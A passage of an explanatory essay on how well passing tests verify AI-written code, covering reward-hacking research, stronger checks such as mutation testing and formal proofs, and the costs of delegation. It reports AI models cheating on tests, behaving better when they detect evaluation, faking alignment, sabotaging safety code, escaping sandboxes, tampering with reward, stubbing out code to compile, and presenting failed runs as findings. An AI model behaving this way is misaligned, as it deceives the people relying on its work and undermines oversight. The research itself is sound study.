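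The same models can look much worse on another test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a researcher at Goodhart Labs, reports a cheating rate of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time, but this fell to 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same change had little effect on the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, low cheating rates in an obvious test may overstate how honestly the model works elsewhere.

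The researcher also gave Fable 5.2 the Terminal-Bench task of speeding up part of NetworkX, with a target that was hard to reach honestly. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part that the grader timed, and it tuned its code to the grader's examples. Exploiting a weak measurement in this way is harder to spot than editing a test, and closer to what a user would encounter.

### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

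A model that learns to cheat on tests might learn only that, or it might learn something broader, such as that instructions don't matter when a score is at stake. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text and told it about ways to cheat, through prompts or extra training documents. They then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its products and that were open to such cheating.

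The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code for safety research, including the code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar chats but did not fully stop the misbehaviour when it worked as an agent.

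The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such behaviour. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic came closer to showing this by training a model the size of those in its Opus series on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat.

In simulations where another language model generated the results of every action, this model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward, all to succeed at its assigned task. Neither the model before this training nor the public Claude models went as far. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the detailed account, found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage, and the model seemed to care about reward only within the current task. The earlier study had found sabotage, so what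 a model picks up from cheating evidently depends on how it learned to cheat.

### Cheating without further training

Models can also start cheating because of what they see while working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, none of which received further training. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions that forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

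Among agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, while 33% cheated in the first round of working in teams, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they were given an empty team record without it. Anyone who delegates work and accepts it because it passes tests is telling the agent much the same thing.

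After an accepted cheat appeared in the team's shared record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Rejecting cheats reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and the record also shows a working method to agents whose correct solutions keep failing. Both probably matter, because when Vaid changed only the label, agents copied an accepted cheat far more often than a rejected one, but most still copied the rejected one.

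Vaid planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, or to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over to new problems more often within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. The 70% fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

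Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and differences in training may explain its behaviour. So the setting can bring out cheating, but how easily depends on the model.

### Does training on tests leave more hidden defects?

Most of the evidence above comes from observing finished models, which differ in their data, size, safety training and much else. To show that training on tests leads models to write code with more of the faults that tests miss, a study has to change the training.

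Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning that included mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. They tested the models in eight situations where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. The check looked only for an answer in the right format, and the researchers counted inventing a summary as hacking the task.

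Hacking was 32% to 170% more frequent after training in all four pairs. At those rates of increase, a model that hacked 20% of the time would rise to between 26% and 54%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-programming situations and quadrupled in programming ones. Part of the rise may come from greater ability, since the untrained models sometimes made too little progress to have a chance to cheat. The study also has no models trained for as long with better tests, so it can't separate the effect of flawed rewards from that of reinforcement learning in general.

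OpenAI instead studied a single training run. It calls a model "reward-seeking" when the model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines four stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training, and cites earlier work in which the model reasoned about its grader more as the run went on. This comparison holds the model and the method constant, but again not the quality of the tests.

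| Study | What differed between the models or runs | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Before or after reinforcement learning | More hacking after it in all four pairs |
| Anthropic, 80 environments | Before or after training on hackable tasks | More severe misbehaviour in simulations |
| *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* | Whether training presented hacking as acceptable | Less misbehaviour of other kinds when it did |
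| Zhong and colleagues | Models, instructions and access to tests, but no training | Cheating from 1% to over 85% |
| Vaid | What the agents saw, but no training | Cheating from 4% to 94% |

Together these papers make a strong case that reinforcement learning with flawed checks makes models more likely to cheat. None of them counts ordinary hidden defects, such as the mismatched values in `PolyFit` or a supplier export that still has the customers' bug. It remains unproven that training on tests makes those defects more common, and it may well reduce their total number by making more of the code right. In the simplified model, right solutions rose from 38% to 60% of all attempts, although the undetected mistake also rose from 25% to 40%.

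AuraForge comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares training on solutions selected with AI-written security tests to training on solutions selected with the maintainers' own tests, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with ordinary tests and one with much stronger ones, and then independently check the code each copy writes.

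### Better rewards and better instructions

Hiding the tests removes the easiest ways to cheat. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that it cut successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores, but it mainly stopped the models that cheated by editing tests. These results come from models that were already trained. Hiding tests during training should likewise make it harder for a model to write special cases for them, but the model would still be rewarded for honest mistakes that the tests miss.

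A rubric can reward qualities that tests can't measure. Suppose passing the tests is worth 0.8 and a reviewing model adds 0.2 for tidy code. If only one of the three right solutions in the group of eight is tidy, and both false passes are untidy, the average reward is 0.525. The tidy solution's reward is 0.475 above average, and the other four passes are each 0.275 above. Training then favors tidy code, but it still reinforces the false passes as much as the untidy right solutions unless the reviewing model detects that the false passes are wrong.

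Models can fool the reviewer too. METR expects models to learn to convince a judge wherever a judge gives the reward, and Anthropic has seen something similar. One of Anthropic's rewards for Mythos Preview was meant to encourage honesty, but the model earned it by adding excessive disclaimers.

Developers can also punish a model whenever a monitor detects cheating. METR warns that this can teach the model to cheat less noticeably, and Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which that happened under strong training. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them. Anthropic's freeze did this on a large scale. The company believes its checks are a major reason its public models behaved better than the one trained on 80 flawed environments. It also found that training aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce hacking.

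In Anthropic's 2025 study, cheating led to less misbehaviour elsewhere when the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat isn't practising disobedience. Such an instruction can limit the damage from a flawed test that nobody has found, but the model still learns to pass that test with wrong code.

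## Stronger automatic checks and what they leave unchecked

Better rewards and instructions limit the harm a faulty test suite does in training, but they don't fix the suite. A project can also find and fill the gaps in its tests, or use a stronger kind of check. The main options, from roughly weakest to strongest, are mutation testing, tests designed to break the code, comparison with a program that already works, and formal proof.

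### Planting small faults

A mutation testing tool adds one small fault to the code, runs the test suite, and undoes the change before trying another. The suite's mutation score is the share of faults that make a test fail.

Here is the French delivery price from earlier as a separate function, with two tests:

```python
def french_price(weight):
    price = 5 + 2 * weight
    if weight > 20:
        price = price + 10
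    return price

def test_light_parcel():
    assert french_price(3) == 11

def test_heavy_parcel():
    assert french_price(30) == 75
```

Both tests pass, and together they run every line. Suppose the tool plants three faults:

| Planted fault | Price for 3 kg | Price for 30 kg | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 75 | |
| `2 * weight` becomes `3 * weight` | 14 | 105 | Yes |
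| `price + 10` becomes `price - 10` | 11 | 55 | Yes |
| `weight > 20` becomes `weight >= 20` | 11 | 75 | No |

The mutation score is two out of three. The third fault changes the price only for a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms, so the suite needs a test at that weight. A coverage report would not have shown this gap, because coverage was already complete.

Someone still has to decide what the new test should expect. The quickest way is to run the program and copy its answer, 45 euros. But if the shop's rule is "20 kilograms or more", the version with the planted fault was correct, and the new test passes only if the program has the bug.

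A tool also can't add faults to code that nobody wrote. The two tests for the leap-year function get a perfect score by catching two added faults, changing `4` to `5` and changing `==` to `!=`, but the function still lacks the century rule.

The main drawback is computing time, because each fault needs another run of the suite. With 1,000 faults and a ten-minute suite, one machine needs about a week. People may also have to identify changes that don't affect what the program does. For example, if the shop's scales show only whole kilograms, `weight >= 21` means the same as `weight > 20`, so no test can detect a change from one to the other.

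### Writing plausible wrong fixes

Traditional tools plant simple faults, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. SWE-ABS has a language model write whole fixes that are wrong but plausible. Yu and colleagues used it to produce the stronger tests that rejected about a fifth of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes new tests from the issue, the human fix and the existing tests, and loosens any that demand incidental details of the human fix.
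2. A tool finds the code that affects the fix or depends on it, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test runs.
3. The model writes variants of the human fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant is really wrong.
4. If the new tests accept a wrong variant, the model writes a test to reject it. If they reject a correct one, the model loosens the test responsible.

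One of the tasks is to change how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The essential difference between the human fix and 25 of the agents' patches was this:

```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd         # 25 agents' patches
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)    # human fix
```

The original test used only a password stored as text. If a settings file gives the password as the number 12345, the first version crashes, because an environment variable must be text.

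The first step alone made at least one previously passing patch fail on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised that number only to 198, while adding tests aimed at wrong variants raised it to 251. This is further evidence that coverage is a poor guide to a test suite's quality. With all the new tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

SWE-ABS cost about $5 for each task whose tests it strengthened, but it also needed human work. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and had to correct those for 53, which still required details specific to the human fix. The method also starts from a correct fix, which a team doesn't have when it asks an agent for a new feature.

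### An audit of programming contests

AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, accepts a program if it passes a hidden set of official tests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) used coding agents to look for wrong programs among 20,375 accepted programs written by human contestants.

Five agents worked separately on 106 problems. For each problem, an agent saw the statement and one accepted solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs. It did not see the official tests or the programs under audit. The researchers ran the inputs on those programs and compared the output with the majority answer of eight accepted solutions. A separate program checked that each input was within the limits in the problem statement.

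One agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample. The five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%. Typical time per problem ranged from about 6 to 23 minutes for the four agents with usable records.

The agents' inputs also made many possibly correct programs look wrong. Codex's inputs made 729 programs fail reproducibly, but the researchers decided not to count 140 of these as wrong. For 125 of them, a larger group of accepted solutions agreed with the program, and for the other 15, the outputs differed only by rounding. Across the five agents, the researchers also dropped 1,094 programs that failed only on inputs the problem statement forbids. An author then checked 203 of the remaining findings by hand and overturned none.

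The official tests were still slightly better at catching ordinary mistakes. Of the 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 93.6%, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests and 82.7% for random inputs. Codex's tests missed 1,136 wrong programs that the official tests caught. The agents' tests are therefore a useful addition to a good suite but not a replacement for it.

Models write tests that catch more wrong programs when they can run the tests and revise them. On newer problems from another contest site, Codeforces, Xie and colleagues compared an agent with the same model answering in a single step. The agent's tests caught 90% of the known wrong programs, compared with 67% for the single-step tests.

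Contest problems are unusually easy to audit because the statement is exact, the selected problems have only one right output for each input, and many people have solved them independently. A vote among solutions can still fail if they share a misreading of the problem. On one problem, a new solution written to check the findings made the same mistake as the wrong programs, and only a brute-force solution, which tries every possibility, exposed it. An accounting program is harder to audit because there is usually no other correct version to compare it with.

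### Comparing with a program that already works

Porting a program means rewriting it in another language without changing what it does. The old program is then an oracle, because its output is the expected answer for any input. A tester can run both versions on a million inputs and look for differences without working out any answers by hand. The tester can also reuse the old program's tests if they don't depend on the language it was written in.

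Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner had an interest in the result.

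The port of Bun from Zig to Rust was meant to eliminate recurring memory bugs. Programmers using Zig release memory themselves, and Bun sometimes used memory after releasing it, or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same suite of about a million assertions could check both versions.

In addition to running the tests, Sumner had two more instances of Claude review each piece of new code and look for reasons it was wrong. In one case, the code called a library to close a connection but freed the connection's memory immediately, before the library had closed it. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake before it reached users.

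When Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the suite later passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

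By 19 July the Rust version was running inside Claude Code on millions of devices, according to Willison (2026), although Bun itself had released it only in preview builds. Use on that scale would reveal common failures quickly, but it doesn't give a defect rate, and rare memory errors can take much longer to appear.

The case for relying on tests when delegating work is strongest for a port like this. The existing program already defined the requirements, and the test suite came from the existing project, so the agents could not have built the same misreading into both the code and its tests. The agents did retry until the tests passed, which usually makes a pass weaker evidence, but code is much less likely to satisfy a million assertions by accident than the single test that decides many SWE-bench tasks.

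Comparing the new program with the old one still misses mistakes they share, so a faithful port of the leap-year function would pass even though it gets 1900 wrong. Comparison also doesn't assess the new code's structure. Sumner asked for Rust that closely followed the Zig original, and planned to rewrite it gradually in a more natural style, with fewer sections in which Rust's compiler doesn't fully check memory use. The method is also little help with a new feature, because the old program has no output to compare.

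### Proving that a program is correct

A formal proof covers every input. Someone writes a specification, meaning a statement in a formal language of what the program must do, and a person or an AI model writes a proof that the program meets it. A small checking program then verifies each step. Suppose the task is to write a program that compresses files. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, a natural requirement looks roughly like this:

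```lean
theorem round_trip (file : Bytes) :
    decompress (compress file) = file
```

The theorem is that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original. No number of tests could establish this. But a program whose `compress` and `decompress` functions both return their input unchanged also satisfies the theorem without compressing anything, so the specification also needs a condition about size. No compressor that preserves all its data can shrink every file, so somebody has to decide which files must shrink.

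AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In March 2026, de Moura reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the library's tests, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, says nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

Ordinary software tasks are harder to specify. In *SWE-PROOF* (September 2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues produced formal specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the tasks with different kinds of help. The ranges below cover three verification tools.

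| What the agent had | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

A correct specification helped a great deal, but it didn't have to be formal to raise the test score. The agent seems to have gained mostly from knowing what the code had to do. It gained nothing from writing its own specification and proving that its code met it.

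Ma and colleagues also searched for inputs on which the unaided agent's patches behaved differently from the human fix. The patches passed the tests on 85.0% of tasks, but on only 58.2% did they pass without the search finding a difference. The search therefore found a difference in about 32% of the passing patches. (The paper gives 26.8%, which is the gap in percentage points.) Wang and colleagues found a similar rate, 29.6%, with older agents, but many of those differences involved behavior the issue didn't specify, so 32% probably overestimates the share of wrong patches.

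### A correct proof of an incomplete statement

One of these tasks is the Django crash on extremely large dates, which has the hidden test that demands the output "0-0-0". Django already handled ordinary invalid dates, such as 31 February, by returning the user's numbers as text. The agent extended that handling to cover the large numbers:

```python
try:
    date = datetime.date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
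except (ValueError, OverflowError):    # OverflowError added
    return "%s-%s-%s" % (y or 0, m or 0, d or 0)
```

The human fix treats the two errors separately:

```python
except OverflowError:
    return "0-0-0"
```

The agent then wrote a specification that, in effect, required a formatted date for valid dates and the fallback for any other input, and it proved that its code met this specification. But for the year 1234567821345678, the agent's code returns "1234567821345678-1-1", which still contains the number that caused the crash, and Django will try to read it as a date again. The human version returns text that the form rejects as invalid, so the user gets an ordinary error message.

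The proof is correct, but the specification treats both errors as one case and does not mention the returned text. The agent had printed the wrong output while testing its patch and took it as evidence that the crash was gone.

In the run that included this attempt, the agent proved 498 of its 500 solutions correct against its own specifications. Of those, 86.1% passed the hidden tests, compared with 85.0% without proofs. A proof against the agent's own specification was therefore almost no evidence that the code would pass the hidden tests.

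When the agent had to write only a specification, 56% of its attempts passed an audit by other AI models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered too little of what the issue required. The researchers' own specifications were better partly because the researchers had the human fix and the hidden tests. Their specification for the date task requires "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a few specifications contain more information than the issue does, so this may explain some of the improvement in the table.

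The proofs also cover only a version of the changed code that the verifier can handle, and they assume that the surrounding code behaves as described. Further tests and AI reviewers check that this version matches the real code and that the assumption holds, but nobody has proved either. For 22 of 266 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers could not write a useful specification of this kind because the fix mostly renamed or moved code, or changed something other than the values that functions return. A proof about results would likewise not distinguish the two versions of the delivery calculation.

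### Proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians face the same problem in a purer form, because a theorem has no users or surrounding code. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean for mathematicians, shows how easily someone could misstate it. The faulty version looks much like this:

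```lean
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) :
    x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In Lean, `ℕ` includes zero. If x, y and z are all zero, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so anyone who tried would quickly find the mistake.

Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the theorem also assumed that n is less than 2, Lean would accept a short proof, because no number is both greater than 2 and less than 2.

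A proof can also be correct but concern a different result from the one a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, the claimed result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume it did.

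Reading the statement can be a large job. The AI company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. To be sure what the formal statement says, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who had done so carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false. This argument is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, but weaker for a new result.

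Checking the proof is much easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. Very large proofs still need powerful hardware. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena author could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug in the part that checks proofs, so even this step can go wrong, though a misleading statement is a more common problem.

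### Graders for scientific and engineering code

Scientific programs often produce approximate numbers, so whoever writes a check has to decide how much error to allow. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, September 2026) describes a benchmark with ten tasks to revive scientific software that no longer ran and thirteen to build engineering programs from public specifications. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every task at least once.

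The researchers also recorded 28 faults in their own graders. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model.

Some false fails came from impossible requirements. The researchers solved every case by the prescribed method and found four error limits that it could not meet. Another fault emerged when three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference, which had used a scale factor missing from the specification. Agreement between models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four programs produced the same area and the reference was still right, because the grader had measured the shape differently from the program that generated the reference.

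One faulty program passed because the threshold for full marks was 90%. It was supposed to turn circuit descriptions into working designs, and it earned full marks with 12 correct designs out of 13, even though the grader had proved the thirteenth wrong.

The other was in a task to write a program that simulates flowing fluids. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and calculates how the flow changes in each cell. The task's test cases had known exact solutions, and the specification printed the formulas. One 134-line submission had no grid and, in outline, did this:

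```python
def simulate(case, time):
    return {
        "velocity": printed_formula(case, time),
        "divergence": 0.0,    # never calculated
    }
```

Divergence shows whether the simulation creates or loses fluid, and should be close to zero. The submission failed at first, but it passed every check after the researchers corrected the name of one output. The submission would be useless for flows without a known formula, which are the flows people need such programs for.

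The three strongest models had written real solvers, but no one could tell this from their scores. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that had relied on those scores, and they recommend that the grader calculate values such as the divergence itself from the submitted results. That would catch an invented number, but it could miss a submission that copied the formulas printed in the task, because those formulas probably also give a divergence near zero. To catch copying, the grader would also need to test flows whose solution is not in the task.

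False passes are probably more common than the count of 24 to 2 suggests, because people investigate when a strong model fails but rarely when it passes.

### From reading code to reading specifications

Each of these checks relies on something else to determine the right answer, and people still have to judge whether that answer is what they want.

| Check | Source of the right answer | What people still have to judge |
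|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Whoever writes the missing tests | Whether each new expected answer is right |
| Tests designed to break the code | A human fix, or a vote among accepted solutions | Whether a difference is really an error |
| Comparison with an old program | The old program | Whether users still want the old behaviour |
| Formal proof | The specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |

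The same applies to FrontierCode's rubrics and security tests, because someone first has to describe the criterion or the attack. Stronger checks therefore move human work from reading the code to writing and reading the specification.

This saves a lot of work when the specification is much shorter than what it replaces. A mathematician can check a one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and ignore 13 million lines of proof. For a small repair, the specification can be longer than the fix. The median human fix in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two. The researchers' specification for the date task has ten conditions, some of them technical, for a fix that adds two lines, so a maintainer would probably find it quicker to read the fix.

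Reading a specification also takes a different skill. The agents' specifications were seldom wrong about the code they described, and their usual fault was leaving something out. A reviewer can notice a false condition by reading it, but noticing a missing one requires knowing what the users need.

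## When delegating on the strength of passing tests still pays

No check catches everything, so anyone who delegates work has to decide how much to check it. The verification-cost account compares the effort of checking with the effort of doing the work. It largely leaves out the consequences of mistakes that pass the check, which often determine whether delegating was a good idea.

### Adding the cost of hidden defects

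The gain from delegating one task is

net gain = labour saved − agent cost − checking cost − (excess rate of hidden defects × loss per defect)

A hidden defect here is a fault in work that passed the check, so the hidden defect rate is the share of passing work that is faulty, or one minus the precision of a pass. Only the excess over the rate in human work counts against delegating, because people's code has hidden defects too.

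In this invented example, a task takes $400 worth of a person's time. An agent does it for $10, and running the tests costs $1, so delegating saves $389 before counting defects. Of the changes that pass the tests, 10% of the agent's have a hidden defect, compared with 4% of a person's. Delegating 100 such tasks therefore adds six hidden defects, and it still saves money if each costs less than about $6,500 (389 / 0.06).

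The team could also pay a person $150 to review each change. If review cuts the agent's defect rate from 10% to 3%, it removes seven defects per 100 changes and pays for itself once a defect costs more than 150 / 0.07, or about $2,140.

| Kind of work | Loss per defect | Net gain, tests only | Net gain, tests and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | $50 | $386 | $240 |
| Internal reporting tool | $3,000 | $209 | $269 |
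| Payment system | $50,000 | −$2,611 | $739 |

Reviewing the script would cost $150 to prevent an average loss of $3.50. Relying on tests alone for the payment system loses an average of $2,611 per change, even though nine changes in ten are fine.

The $739 figure is too favourable to the agent, because a payments team would also review a person's code. If review removed the same proportion of defects from human code as from agent code, the human defect rate would fall from 4% to 1.2%, and reviewed agent work would cost $511 more per change than reviewed human work. When both are reviewed, delegation saves money only if the loss per defect is below about $21,600.

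The break-even point also depends on how difficult the work is. The test suite in the first section, which passed one in five wrong attempts, had a precision of 88% on easier tasks and 56% on harder ones. With the same costs and a human defect rate of 4%, delegation would break even at a loss of about $5,000 on the easier tasks and $960 on the harder ones. The real difference is probably smaller, since people also make more mistakes on hard tasks and take longer to do them.

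The average loss per defect is hard to estimate from experience. Suppose 99 defects in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $10,100, well above the break-even point for tests alone. But a team that has seen only a few dozen defects has probably seen only $100 ones, and will conclude that skipping the review is safe.

### What makes a defect expensive

How much a mistake costs depends partly on how soon someone notices it. An online shop that undercharges by two cents on each of 10,000 orders a day loses $200 if someone spots the error after a day and $73,000 if it takes a year. A crash usually does less damage than a plausible wrong number because it is obvious. The version of the `PolyFit` fault that didn't crash, and instead drew a curve through pairs of values that weren't in the data, could stay in use for years.

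Relying on passing tests is also less risky when the team can quickly return to the previous version, because it can then stop the harm from a bug without understanding the bug. A practitioner writing for LeadDev describes an outage in which one team insisted that its new service couldn't be the cause, until removing the service restored the system at once. The team may never have found a satisfactory explanation.

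But restoring old code doesn't undo harm the new code has already done, such as leaking medical records or sending money to the wrong account. When a change could cause such harm, a team has to catch the defect before release or limit how much the new code can do at first. If the shop had released its faulty prices to 1% of customers, it would have lost $2 on the first day.

Spotify's experience suggests that companies have to invest in preventing defects and limiting their damage as agents speed up development. The company's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, Spotify changed its testing, its ability to undo releases, and its observability, meaning how well engineers can see what running software is doing. Better testing lowers the rate of hidden defects,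 and the other two reduce the loss from each defect.

A defect may harm someone other than the person who gains from delegating. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Patients bore much of the harm, although they had no say in how carefully anyone checked the tool. Likewise, the healthcare application in Deng and colleagues' audit put customers at risk by exposing their information.

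In the invented example, suppose the company bears only a tenth of the loss from each defect and its customers bear the rest. Relying on tests alone then looks profitable to the company up to a loss of about $65,000 per defect, but above $6,500 it leaves the company and its customers worse off overall. Liability rules, refunds and contracts can shift more of the loss back to the company, which gives it a reason to check more.

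Finally, defects can accumulate. If a team merges 500 changes a month with an excess defect rate of 6%, it adds 30 extra hidden defects a month. If it finds and repairs 20 of them each month, 120 remain after a year. Some will become harder to remove, because later code will rely on the wrong behaviour and new tests may require it.

Higher volume makes this worse even if the defect rate stays the same. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026). The figures don't include Anthropic's defect rate, but any company whose volume rose twelvefold would have to cut its defect rate by more than 90% to keep the daily number of new defects constant.

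### How much labour delegation saves

The saving is $400 only if the person does nothing else on the task. In practice somebody has to describe the work, deal with failed attempts and correct what comes back. METR's rough estimates from its first 18 tasks imply that making a passing pull request mergeable takes about a third as long as doing the task from scratch, so an agent would save about two thirds of the labour.

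Recent survey results are less encouraging. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a report by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output.

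Models improved much over that year, so worse tools probably didn't cause the fall. Developers may have become better at counting the time they spend on corrections, or may now take fast coding for granted. A different mix of respondents could also explain some of the fall. The leaders' answers suggest that people other than the developer who saves time do some of the checking, so a developer's honest estimate of the time saved can still be too high for the company as a whole.

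In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. The tasks included planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

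But the models may have saved less than 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those tasks if a person had submitted them, and someone would have to find each mistake before fixing it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

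One of the mistakes was a hidden defect outside ordinary programming. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A check for completed output would have passed the experiment because it produced a result. To find the fault, a reader would have had to ask why so many answers were missing.

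In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard. A top benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's work can be sent out uncorrected.

Epoch's result also understates how much work its researchers can delegate. They removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop the tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models can't do.

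### Delivery stability in the DORA surveys

The longest-running evidence on whether faster development breaks more software comes from DORA, a research programme that Google has owned since 2018. Its 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA measures instability mainly through two rates (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a problem needing immediate repair, and the rework rate is the share of releases that are unplanned fixes for such problems.

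In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to the software company Encore. A year later, adoption was associated with higher output, but Google Cloud (2025) reported that it was still associated with lower stability. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, sums this up in *DORA 2025* as more throughput, often with less stability. Harvey told TechTarget that this was no surprise because teams usually get faster before they get more stable.

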